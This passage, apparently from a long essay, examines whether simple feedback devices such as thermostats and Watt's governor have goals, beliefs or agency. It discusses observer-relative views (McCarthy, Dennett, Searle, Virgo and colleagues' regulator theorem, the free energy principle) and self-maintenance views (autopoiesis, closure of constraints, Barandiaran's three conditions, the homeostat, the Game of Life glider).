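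William Bechtel answered in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses it for that information. Watt put the arms there because the valve had to be controlled by something that varied with the speed. The lag is not a serious objection, since a thermometer that takes a minute to respond still indicates the temperature. Anthony Chemero later took a middle position, arguing that one can describe the governor in terms of representations, but that this adds nothing new once one has the equations. Bechtel's reply seems persuasive to me as an account of what the arms are for, though he concedes that the representation is about as simple as one can be.

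Even if Bechtel is right, the governor does not contain a model of the engine or its load. Its arms indicate the present speed, much as a thermostat's sensor indicates the present temperature, and Thobani says that not every representation is a model. The governor is also not a counterexample to the internal model principle, because it does not cancel disturbances exactly: it needs a lasting error in speed to hold the valve further open under a heavier load.

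The governor and integral control respond differently when the sensor is disconnected. The governor's arms drop once the engine no longer drives them, whatever the load was before. If the error signal in the thermostat with integral action is stuck at zero, the heater keeps supplying 5 kW, and the room stays at 20 °C until the weather changes.

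## The view that goals and beliefs are attributed by an observer

Van Gelder and Bechtel disagreed about whether the arms of a governor represent the engine's speed, but both treated the answer as depending only on the governor. Another tradition holds that the answer depends partly on the person describing the system. An observer may treat a thermostat as an agent with a goal and a few beliefs, which raises the questions of what justifies this treatment and what it achieves.

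### What a thermostat could believe

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. His example turns the heat on a degree below the setting and off a degree above it. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about the weather or even about whether the heat is on, and it does not believe that it believes anything.

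McCarthy argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. The ascribed beliefs should be reasonably consistent, respond to observation, and lead to actions that serve the ascribed goals. There should also be as few of them as possible, so we should ascribe none to a stone, which has no behaviour to explain.

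McCarthy admitted that engineers can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them, and chose the example because its simplicity makes it clear what such an ascription involves. Ascribing beliefs can still help with repairs, though. When it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's own house, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The fault turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. McCarthy would also say that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it this way helps the repairer tell a broken connection from a broken sensor.

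In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the "intentional stance" can be used to predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity. Taking this stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. To avoid counting everything as a believer, Dennett excluded systems for which this strategy adds no predictive power. One could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, but everyone already knows that it will do nothing.

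Dennett called the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so its belief that the room is too cold is only a belief that some A is too F. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its belief is about one boiler only because someone connected the thermostat to that boiler.

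Suppose we give the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes. Eventually we can't imagine it working in any other setting, and Dennett would say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. There is no "magic moment" between the thermostat and a person at which real representation begins.

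### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) found it absurd that a "hunk of metal on the wall" should have beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children. He argued that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and that a thermostat is not a candidate for having them. In his view, people describe tools in mental terms because tools serve human purposes, as when they say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Searle added that the difference between minds and other things cannot depend on the observer, since anyone could then decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds. A theory on which thermostats have beliefs would also fail as a theory of mind, because it could not explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

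McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery. He thought a belief was worth ascribing only when it was the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. For example, a child learns something true about the furnace when told that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count empty sets and single objects, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

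Dennett responds to the worry that goals and beliefs depend on the observer by arguing that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who predict Wall Street by calculating the path of every particle. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they do not also see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. By this standard, a hurricane does not become a mind just because somebody chooses to treat it as one.

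This is a good answer about hurricanes, but it does not address Searle's conviction that a believer needs something more than a predictable pattern. Searle says he is asserting, not arguing, that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not. The two sides are fairly close on thermostats, since Searle considers talk of their beliefs a metaphor and McCarthy considers it a handy description of very limited scope. They disagree much more about people, because Dennett thinks human beliefs differ from a thermostat's only in degree, though by an enormous degree.

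### The theorem of Virgo and colleagues

In 2025 Virgo and colleagues gave this view a mathematical form, as part of a research programme on "as-if" agency that builds on Dennett. They proved a theorem, meant to replace Conant and Ashby's, that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

The agent and the environment are two coupled machines that advance in discrete steps, without randomness. The agent has a state x, which determines its action r(x). The environment has a state y. Given the action, a function e produces the environment's next state y′ and a sensor value s, and a function u then produces the agent's next state x′ from its old state and the sensor value:

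(y′, s) = e(y, r(x))

x′ = u(x, s)

The observer next specifies a good set G, which contains all the acceptable pairs (x, y). If G restricts only y, the agent's task is to regulate its surroundings, as a thermostat does. If it restricts only x, the task is to regulate the agent itself, as when an animal keeps its body temperature within limits.

The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty regulating set R of pairs that lies inside G and is forward-closed, which means that a system in R at one step is still in R at the next. A system that starts in R therefore stays in G forever.

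This notion of regulation is weak because it requires only one suitable starting state. A pencil balanced perfectly on its point would satisfy it, although the slightest touch would knock the pencil over. To require the persistence and plasticity that Nagel had in mind, the observer has to include the disturbances in the environment and choose a regulating set that contains many starting states.

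#### A thermostat with two states

Suppose that in each step a room warms by one degree if its heater is on and cools by one degree if the heater is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches the heater on at 20 °C or below, switches it off at 22 °C or above, and leaves it unchanged at 21 °C. The good set contains every pair of temperature and heater state in which the temperature is 20, 21 or 22 °C.

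Start with the heater on at 20 °C. The room warms to 21 °C and the heater stays on. The room then warms to 22 °C and the heater goes off. Next the room cools to 21 °C and the heater stays off, and finally it cools to 20 °C and the heater comes on again. The system has returned to its starting point, so these four pairs form a regulating set:

R = {(on, 20), (on, 21), (off, 22), (off, 21)}

The other two pairs in the good set can't belong to any regulating set. With the heater on at 22 °C the room goes to 23 °C, and with the heater off at 20 °C it goes to 19 °C.

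The observer can now read beliefs off R. The belief map ψ assigns to each state of the agent all the environment states that occur with it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Thus "on" means "it is 20 or 21", and "off" means "it is 21 or 22". The beliefs only count as beliefs if they change sensibly as readings come in. Imagine a perfect reasoner who knows that the environment is in some set B of states, takes action a and receives the sensor value s. This reasoner can conclude that the environment is now in the set

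update(B, a, s) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}

Virgo and colleagues require the agent's next belief to contain everything in this set. It may contain more, which amounts to forgetting some of what the reading revealed. The two-state thermostat meets the condition every time:

| Heater and attributed belief | New reading | What a perfect reasoner concludes | Next state and attributed belief |
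|---|---|---|---|
| On: 20 or 21 | 21 | It is 21 | On: 20 or 21 |
| On: 20 or 21 | 22 | It is 22 | Off: 21 or 22 |
| Off: 21 or 22 | 21 | It is 21 | Off: 21 or 22 |
| Off: 21 or 22 | 20 | It is 20 | On: 20 or 21 |

The thermostat loses information in every row of the table, because a device with two states cannot store the exact temperature that the reading gives. Without the allowance for forgetting, the example would fail. Any reading not in the table, such as 25 while the heater is on, is impossible according to the attributed belief. A perfect reasoner would then be left with the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so the condition holds automatically.

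#### Why the two descriptions are equivalent

To describe what the agent wants, Virgo and colleagues read a second map off the good set:

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}

In the example, φ is "20, 21 or 22" whether the heater is on or off. An agent is a "subjective good regulator" if its beliefs update consistently, ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every state x, and ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one state. This means that the agent always believes its goal is satisfied, and that in at least one state its beliefs are not absurd.

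The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with sets G and R, exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the maps φ and ψ. The proof matches the conditions one by one.

Forward closure says that if (x, y) is in R, so is the next pair (x′, y′). Since "(x, y) is in R" and "y is in ψ(x)" mean the same thing, this says that whenever y is in ψ(x), y′ is in ψ(x′). Now take all the states y in ψ(x) that would produce a particular sensor value s. Their successors are exactly the states in update(ψ(x), r(x), s), and the agent's next state is u(x, s) in every case. So R is forward-closed if and only if

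update(ψ(x), r(x), s) lies inside ψ(u(x, s))

for every x and s, which is the condition for consistent beliefs. The remaining two conditions follow directly from the definitions. R is non-empty if and only if some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R lies inside G if and only if every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).

The proof needs none of the special assumptions behind the internal model principle, so the theorem also covers on-off thermostats. But it depends on discrete steps and no randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say that it is not obvious how to extend it to random systems.

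### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop achieves its goal of holding a door open just by being there. It has one state, one action and one possible sensor value, so a regulating set amounts to a set of environment states. The theorem lets an observer attribute one unchanging belief to the doorstop, that the environment's state is in this set. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the model trivial because it doesn't depend on the doorstop's state. An observer could attribute the same kind of belief to a heater stuck at 3 kW if the weather never changed and its room stayed at 20 °C.

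At the other extreme is a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects one at a time. The beliefs attributed to the detective would track what he or she has found out. The two-state thermostat is close to the doorstop on this scale. It has two beliefs, which overlap at 21 °C, and it moves between them in response to readings.

This is how the theorem accounts for creatures and robots that perform well with no apparent model. They all have one, but it may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues therefore do not share Conant and Ashby's view that engineers must build a model, since people design simple devices such as doorstops without doing so.

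### What the observer has to choose

Virgo and colleagues list three choices an observer must make. The first is which part of the world to treat as the agent. Their definitions are almost symmetrical, so with small changes to the order of events, an observer could treat the room as the agent and attribute beliefs about the heater to it.

The observer also chooses the goal, because nothing in the movements of the two machines marks any state as good. For a robot, the good set might come from the designer's specification. For an animal, it might represent a hypothesis about evolution.

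Finally, the same goal may have several regulating sets. If we widen the good set in the example to run from 19 to 23 °C, the four original pairs still form a regulating set, and relative to that set "on" means "20 or 21". The largest regulating set now has eight pairs, and relative to it "on" means "anything from 19 to 22". The thermostat and its behavior from any given starting point are the same in both cases.

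The observer can also choose the model, and McCarthy's candle shows why this matters. Suppose a candle makes the sensor read three degrees too high, so the room cycles between 17 and 19 °C. If the observer keeps the model of a room without a candle, "off" still means "21 or 22", and the thermostat is wrong. But the theorem also applies to the room with the candle if the observer takes 17 to 19 °C as the goal. Then "off" means "18 or 19", and the thermostat is right. The beliefs that the theorem constructs from a regulating set are always true while the system stays in that set. An observer who says that the candle fools the thermostat therefore needs a reason to prefer the first model, such as the householder's wishes or the conditions the device was designed for.

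Dennett's tank example also applies here. If we replace degrees with litres and the heater with a pump, the same two-state device keeps between 20 and 22 litres in a tank that would otherwise drain, and "on" means "20 or 21 litres". The theorem yields both interpretations and gives no basis for choosing between them.

However, the observer's choices are not arbitrary. If a thermostat holds a room at 20 to 22 °C, an observer who interprets "on" as the belief that the room is at 35 °C is attributing a false belief to it. Like Dennett, Virgo and colleagues regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real features of the system. They also mention that one might remove the observer altogether by studying every possible boundary and goal at once, scoring them, or giving priority to an organism's continued existence.

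### Whether such attributions explain anything

Virgo and colleagues describe the maps ψ and φ as the sets R and G "in disguise". The switching rule explains why the thermostat succeeds. The beliefs cannot explain this, because an observer has to know that the thermostat keeps the room between 20 and 22 °C before constructing them. By Dennett's own test, the doorstop's belief is no better than the lectern's, and the two-state thermostat's beliefs add no predictions to those the switching rule already gives.

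Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a stricter test, the "unity condition". Talk of beliefs and desires is justified only if it groups together episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus always triggers one movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal stalks, digs or climbs depending on the circumstances, and these movements share only the fact that each is likely to bring it food. A physiologist could explain each episode separately and in more depth, but could not predict that the animal will go after a particular rabbit by one means or another.

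A household thermostat fails this test, because one kind of reading always has the same effect on one switch. McCarthy pointed out that what thermostats believe varies less than the mechanisms they use to measure temperature, but "closes a switch when the reading is too low" also covers all of them without mentioning belief. Dennett's improved thermostat might pass. If it lit the boiler on one day, sealed a window on another and ordered fuel on a third, "does what will warm the room" might be the only description that covers all three actions. Bennett's condition is a matter of degree, but he notes that a thing can still fail to meet it at all.

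If calling a system an agent means only that the intentional strategy predicts its behaviour, we still need to explain why the strategy works. A commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this point about AI systems in connection with AI risk. Dennett distinguishes two kinds of explanation. One is that somebody designed the system, or evolution shaped it, to do what it ought to do. The other describes the system's machinery, which is easy for a thermostat but was not yet possible for a person when Dennett wrote.

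### The governor as a maker of predictions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is an ambitious attempt to describe feedback in terms of beliefs. According to this principle, a system that persists can be described as if it minimised its variational free energy. This quantity is an upper bound on how surprising the system's sensory input is under a "generative model", a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce the input. In simple cases it reduces to a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. In the related theory of active inference, an agent can reduce these errors either by changing its predictions to fit the world or by acting on the world to make it fit the predictions. On this reading, a thermostat "predicts" 20 °C and heats the room to make the prediction come true.

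Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, applied this to Watt's governor, van Gelder's example of a device without representations. Let θ be the angle of the arms and θ₀ the angle at which the engine's torque matches its load. Close to the steady state, the standard equation for the engine's speed ω is

dω/dt = −sin θ₀ (k/I)(θ − θ₀)

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the height of the arms to the torque.

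To get the same equation from active inference, Baltieri and colleagues gave the governor a generative model. It "observes" θ, which equals a hidden state x plus noise, and it assumes that x returns to θ₀ at a rate α, again with some noise. If μ is the governor's estimate of x, μ′ is its estimate of how fast x is changing, and π₁ and π₂ are the precisions of the two assumptions (one divided by the variance of the noise), the free energy is, apart from a constant,

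F = ½[π₁(θ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))²]

"Perception" changes μ to reduce F, and "action" changes a quantity a to reduce F. Two assumptions complete the derivation. If α is very large, μ settles at θ₀ almost at once, so the governor always "expects" the angle θ₀ whatever it observes. The action then obeys

da/dt = −(∂θ/∂a) π₁(θ − θ₀)

The second assumption sets π₁ to k/I and ∂θ/∂a to sin θ₀. The result is exactly the equation for the engine's speed.

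The derivation is correct, but it reveals little about the governor. The precision π₁ is supposed to represent how much the governor trusts its observations, yet its value comes from the engine. If the engine were fitted with a flywheel with twice the inertia, the governor would count as half as sure of the angle of its own arms, even though the arms were unchanged. The expected angle θ₀ also changes with the load, so the governor "expects" whatever angle the arms will settle at.

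Baltieri and colleagues consider it a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the governor, because the noise terms and the large α represent the observer's uncertainty and modelling choices. They therefore do not take the derivation as evidence that the governor makes predictions. One could just as well call the engine an agent that acts to control what it observes of the governor. They warn that virtually any system may have a description of this kind, in which case the theory would explain little about cognition. They still value the theory as a common mathematical language for control theory, cybernetics and perceptual control theory.

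### Objections to the free energy principle as a theory of agency

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes asks whether the free energy reading ever makes a control system easier to understand. He sets a short quiz on what happens if a thermostat's spring is sticky, if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater runs, if either one is enough, or if the heater can come on only once an hour.

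Anyone who thinks in terms of feedback can answer these questions quickly. A sticky spring makes the temperature swing more widely. If two thermostats in the same room are set to 18 and 20 °C, the temperature stays near 18 °C when both must call for heat and near 20 °C when either is enough. The hourly limit matters only if the heater would otherwise exceed it, so it doesn't affect the 6 kW heater described earlier, which comes on at most once every 80 minutes. Byrnes doubts that anybody would work out these answers by asking what the thermostat predicts.

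Byrnes also objects that the principle is a tautology. It holds for anything that maintains itself, so it cannot imply that an organism learns a model of its surroundings. The principle would apply even to an organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment and had no use for learning. One commenter replied that Hamiltonian mechanics is also nearly a tautology and applies to everything. Byrnes answered that Hamiltonian mechanics keeps coming up when physicists solve practical problems, whereas he had yet to see a specific claim about the brain that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it. Another commenter defended active inference as a separate theory of agency with real content. It may be, but the evidence for it would then have to come from particular brains and behaviour, because the generality of the principle doesn't supply any.

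Byrnes's most useful distinction is between explicit and implicit prediction. A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly, by producing a signal now that is meant to match another signal later. A thermostat produces no such signal, and implicitly "predicts" 20 °C only in the sense that it acts to bring about that temperature. If both count as predictions, the word no longer distinguishes a thermostat from the human cortex, which can build a model of the world and use it to plan.

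A separate dispute concerns the boundary of the agent. In the free energy literature, this boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables between the inside and the outside of a system. Once an observer knows their values, further facts about the outside add no information about the inside. For a thermostat, the sensor reading and the command to the heater might form the blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) distinguish the original blankets, a tool for working with a statistical model, from the later use of blankets as if they were real boundaries in the world. An observer who models the room with different variables may get a different blanket, so the observer must still make the first choice on Virgo and colleagues' list. In reply, Kiefer and Hohwy defend a realist view in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Gomez-Marin,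 in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, sides with the critics and fears that a theory that covers everything in principle may "explain nothing in practice".

Friston himself does not treat thermostats and people alike. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, distinguish kinds of goal-directedness by the "temporal depth" of the generative model. Some systems minimise free energy only in the present moment. Others model what would happen if they acted in different ways, and can choose an action for its expected results. Only the second kind has goals in the sense of intended future states, which may or may not come about. An ordinary thermostat would belong to the first kind.

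This answers the complaint that the theory treats everything alike, but it raises the question about the observer again. If temporal depth is a fact about a system's machinery, then the machinery for planning distinguishes agents from other things, much as Byrnes says, and one can look for it without mentioning free energy. If depth belongs only to the observer's model, then an observer could write a deep model for a thermostat, and the line between agents and other things would again depend on who is describing them.

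## The view that an agent must maintain itself

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue that if a system has goals only relative to an observer, an infinite regress follows. The observer who draws the line between an agent and its surroundings is also an agent, so a second observer has to draw a line around the first, and so on. The regress stops only if some systems mark themselves off from their surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues think that organisms do, and they quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Dennett could reply that no second observer is necessary, because the patterns that make someone an agent exist whether or not anyone looks for them.

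The more direct argument is that an organism has a standard of success that nobody assigned to it, namely the conditions under which it can go on existing. A mammal that loses control of its temperature can die, whereas a thermostat that lets a room fall to 5 °C has failed only by the householder's standard. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the contrast to Aristotle and Kant. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because its maker or user gives it one, while an organism's is intrinsic because its own activity is directed at its growth, survival and reproduction.

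### Systems that produce their own parts

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what they took to be the defining feature of life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going and form its boundary. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting apart.

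In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated this on a grid. A catalyst turned pairs of substrate particles into "links", the links joined into chains, and now and then a link decayed back into substrate. Substrate could pass through a chain, but the catalyst and loose links could not. Sometimes a chain closed around the catalyst, and when a link in the chain decayed, a loose link from inside could fill the gap. Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the program in 1997 and found that this repair relied on a rule missing from the published description. The rule kept the loose links from joining each other too early.

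Maturana and Varela regarded purpose as something observers add, so they did not think autopoiesis gave living things a purpose. Varela later changed his mind. Philosophers who now defend intrinsic purpose mostly rely on a related idea, closure of constraints.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish processes from constraints. Processes are the changes in a system far from thermodynamic equilibrium. A constraint acts on a process but stays the same while the process happens. An artery, for example, directs the flow of blood without being used up by it. Over months the artery needs repair, which depends on oxygen. The oxygen supply depends on the heart, and the heart depends on arteries. A system has closure when its constraints help maintain each other in this way. Matter and energy still flow through it, so it is closed only in its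 constraints.

Stuart Kauffman had described a similar cycle in terms of work. An engine's cylinder makes the expanding gas push a piston instead of spreading in all directions. Without such constraints the gas does no useful work, but building a cylinder also takes work. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) illustrates closure with three constraints, A, B and C, that channel energy into building those same constraints. For example, A could direct the work that builds B, B the work that builds C, and C the work that builds A. A car also has many constraints, but it does not build any of them.

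Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that closure makes an organism purposive without any causation from the future. An organism helps determine the conditions of its own existence by what it does, so its activity partly explains why it exists. For example, a heart exists today partly because it pumped blood yesterday.

### From a candle flame to a bacterium

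Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, starts with a candle flame, which is much simpler than a cell. The flame needs a continual supply of energy, as the heated room does, and goes out under a glass jar, whereas an atom, like the ball in its bowl, stays as it is without any supply. The flame also helps to maintain itself by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, melting the wax and turning it into vapour, and setting up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off waste.

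A flame, however, can only burn, even when the wax is running out. A bacterium such as *E. coli* can switch between swimming and tumbling. Swimming helps to maintain it when it is heading toward food but harms it when it is heading away, so switching keeps it self-maintaining as conditions change. Bickhard calls this "recursive" self-maintenance. He regards autonomy as a matter of degree, with flames near the bottom, bacteria higher up, and many levels above them.

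In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard says that whatever helps to maintain such a system serves a function for it. Functions are therefore relative to systems, so a parasite's heartbeat is functional for the parasite but dysfunctional for its host. Bickhard claims only that it makes a difference to the world whether a flame continues, and that it won't continue without upkeep, not that the flame has an interest in burning. But it also makes a difference to the world whether a rock stays in one piece. The rock needs no upkeep, but it isn't obvious why needing upkeep should make continued existence a standard of success.

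### Adaptivity and the homeostat

A cell either still produces itself or has stopped, so the concept of autopoiesis cannot describe a cell that is doing badly and recovering. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed adding "adaptivity" to it. An adaptive system can detect, at least some of the time, whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive or moving away from them, and when it is approaching them, it acts to move away. Two cells might be equally short of sugar, but if only one responds to its falling reserves by moving elsewhere, only that one is adaptive.

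The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had built a machine with some of this ability, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four units made from Royal Air Force bomb control equipment. Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit's electrical output affected all four. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to live, such as its temperature and blood sugar. The homeostat's essential variables were the angles of its magnets, which were supposed to stay near the centre.

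With some electrical settings the magnets returned to the centre after a push, as in ordinary negative feedback. With others they swung to the ends of their range. When a magnet did this, a switch in its unit stepped to the next of 25 positions, each with different values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnet stayed near the centre. The four switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When Ashby reversed one of the connections, so that a correction became a push in the wrong direction, the machine stepped through combinations until it reached another stable one.

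Ashby called this ultrastability. A fast loop corrects deviations, and a slow loop changes the fast one when it fails. Suppose an electrician wires our room's thermostat the wrong way round, so that the heater runs when the room is too warm. An ordinary thermostat would go on heating a hot room. An ultrastable one would try other connections until the temperature came back into range. (Random search is practical for four units but would take far too long for hundreds that all had to settle at the same time.)

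The homeostat reacts like an adaptive organism, but its continued existence, like a thermostat's, does not depend on how it reacts. Ashby chose the limits its magnets should stay within, and the machine would survive even if they stayed at the ends of their range.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues combine these ideas into three conditions that a system has to meet to be an agent. It must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. It must be the active source of what it does. And it must regulate its activity by a norm of its own. Their test cases show why they want all three:

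| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Is the norm its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if osmosis benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it to food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition is the hardest to state. It can't simply be that the agent supplies the energy, which is how Rosenblueth and colleagues defined active behaviour in 1943. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind but still flies where it wants to. Statistical measures of influence are not much better, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. The diver's contribution was to change the situation a moment earlier. Barandiaran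 and colleagues write this as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

where S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third breaks the symmetry, because for some stretch of time T the agent changes one of the conditions, p. The diver's muscles turn standing on rock into falling through air. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it is often up to the modeller what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so they have not entirely got rid of the observer.

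Their formal definition has two parts. First, an agent is a network of processes that depends on its environment. Each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Second, the agent changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes. A system that only satisfies a norm imposed from outside, such as a function that a programmer wants it to optimise, is therefore not a model of agency.

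The definition does not mention chemistry. The processes could be habits, patterns of brain activity or social practices, and Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to maintain themselves at several of these levels at once. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions do not require an agent to be alive, and uses them to ask whether groups and combinations of people and machines could be autonomous agents. Barandiaran still defends a view of this kind in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), for agents from protocells to humans.

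### A glider and a simulated cell

Randall Beer looked for the simplest individual with limits to what it can survive, and in 2014 published a study of the glider in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The glider is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape as it moves, returning to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The pattern persists even though the cells that make it up change.

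Beer treated the glider as if it were an autopoietic system and worked through the ways its immediate surroundings could affect it. Some arrangements of live cells nearby destroy it, and others leave a glider, perhaps in a different phase or orientation. Beer grouped the harmless arrangements by how the glider responds to them. This set of responses is the glider's "cognitive domain", in Maturana and Varela's very broad sense of "cognitive".

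A small example that is easy to check on squared paper is a glider with one live cell in the middle of its top row, one at the right of its middle row and three in its bottom row. If we add a live cell two squares above the top cell, the new cell dies at once and the glider carries on as before. If we instead add it two squares to the right of the top cell, the whole grid is empty after seven steps.

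The rules of the game and the glider's shape determine which disturbances are fatal, so nobody has to stipulate the glider's limits. However, the glider is not adaptive, because it does nothing to stay within those limits. When it meets the second extra cell, it makes no change that would help it survive. The homeostat is adaptive, but its existence does not depend on staying within its limits.

Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo combined the two in 2010 in a simulated cell. Its metabolism turned food into a product, and the amount of that product directly affected how often the cell tumbled. The cell had no receptors for food, but it still climbed gradients of chemicals that its metabolism could use and moved away from one that inhibited the metabolism, because each chemical affected how well the metabolism ran.

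The bacterium in the table above qualifies as an agent because its metabolism guides it, but real bacteria often work differently. In the 1960s Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise, because its receptors respond to the chemical itself, whether or not it benefits the cell. Natural selection fixed the standard for this behaviour in the cell's receptors, much as a householder sets the standard for a thermostat on its dial. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify reflexes and other behaviour whose mechanism works independently of the rest of the organism. Much of what animals do may fall into this category.

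### A thermostat that can freeze

We can test the view by giving a thermostat something to lose. Suppose it is −10 °C outdoors, the room is at 20 °C, and the thermostat's electronics fail permanently below 0 °C. If the heater stops, the room temperature after t hours is

T = −10 + 30e^(−t/10)

It reaches 0 °C when e^(−t/10) is one third, which is after about 11 hours. By heating the room, the thermostat now preserves itself.

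This device fits the formal definition of 2009 surprisingly well. The switching in the thermostat continues only if the room stays warm, the burning in the heater depends on the switching, and the warming of the room depends on the burning. Each process would stop if we cut it off from the others. The system also varies its fuel intake in a way that keeps all three going. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably exclude it anyway, because they say in a note that the regulation must come from the system as a whole and not from a part with a fixed norm. But this requirement is only implicit in the definition, and they find it hard to spell out.

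The thermostat's survival does not depend on its feedback. A heater stuck at 6 kW would protect the electronics just as well, since it would keep the room 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. Either way, the electronics survive unless the outdoor temperature falls below −30 °C. Turning the heater off when the room is warm enough saves the householder fuel but does not help the thermostat survive.

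We can fix this by supposing that the electronics also fail above 30 °C. When it is 5 °C outdoors, a heater stuck on would warm the room towards 35 °C and destroy them, and the thermostat would prevent this by switching the heater off. The device now switches between two activities according to conditions, and so keeps itself working. Bickhard's description of the bacterium, taken by itself, does not seem to exclude such a device.

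The thermostat still pursues its set point regardless of the consequences for itself. If the householder turns the dial to −5 °C and leaves, the heater stays off, and 11 hours later the electronics are dead, even though the thermostat worked perfectly. Survival is therefore not its goal, although reaching its goal usually helps it survive. Di Paolo's adaptivity requires a response to the danger itself. An engineer could provide one by adding a simple frost guard that overrides the dial if the electronics are at 3 °C and cooling. At that point the device would have about 2.6 hours left without heating, which is plenty of time to act.

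An engineer would have chosen the thermostat's 3 °C setting, but no animal chose the temperature at which it starts to shiver either. If a standard counts as an animal's own when natural selection set it, defenders of the view need to explain why it doesn't count as the thermostat's own when an engineer set it. Their argument rests on the fact that the animal continually rebuilds the tissue that does the regulating, not on the danger it would face if regulation failed. Nothing in the house repairs a cracked joint on the thermostat's circuit board, and the heater and the walls would survive the frost whether or not the thermostat worked. The warmth only prevents frost damage to the electronics, which would last without any heating when it is 5 °C outdoors.

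The device therefore has nothing like a closure of constraints by Montévil and Mossio's standard. If that is why it isn't an agent, the decisive requirement is that an agent produces its own parts. This thermostat doesn't survive its own failures, so the popular argument that thermostats do cannot be the main reason for excluding them.

### Flames and hurricanes

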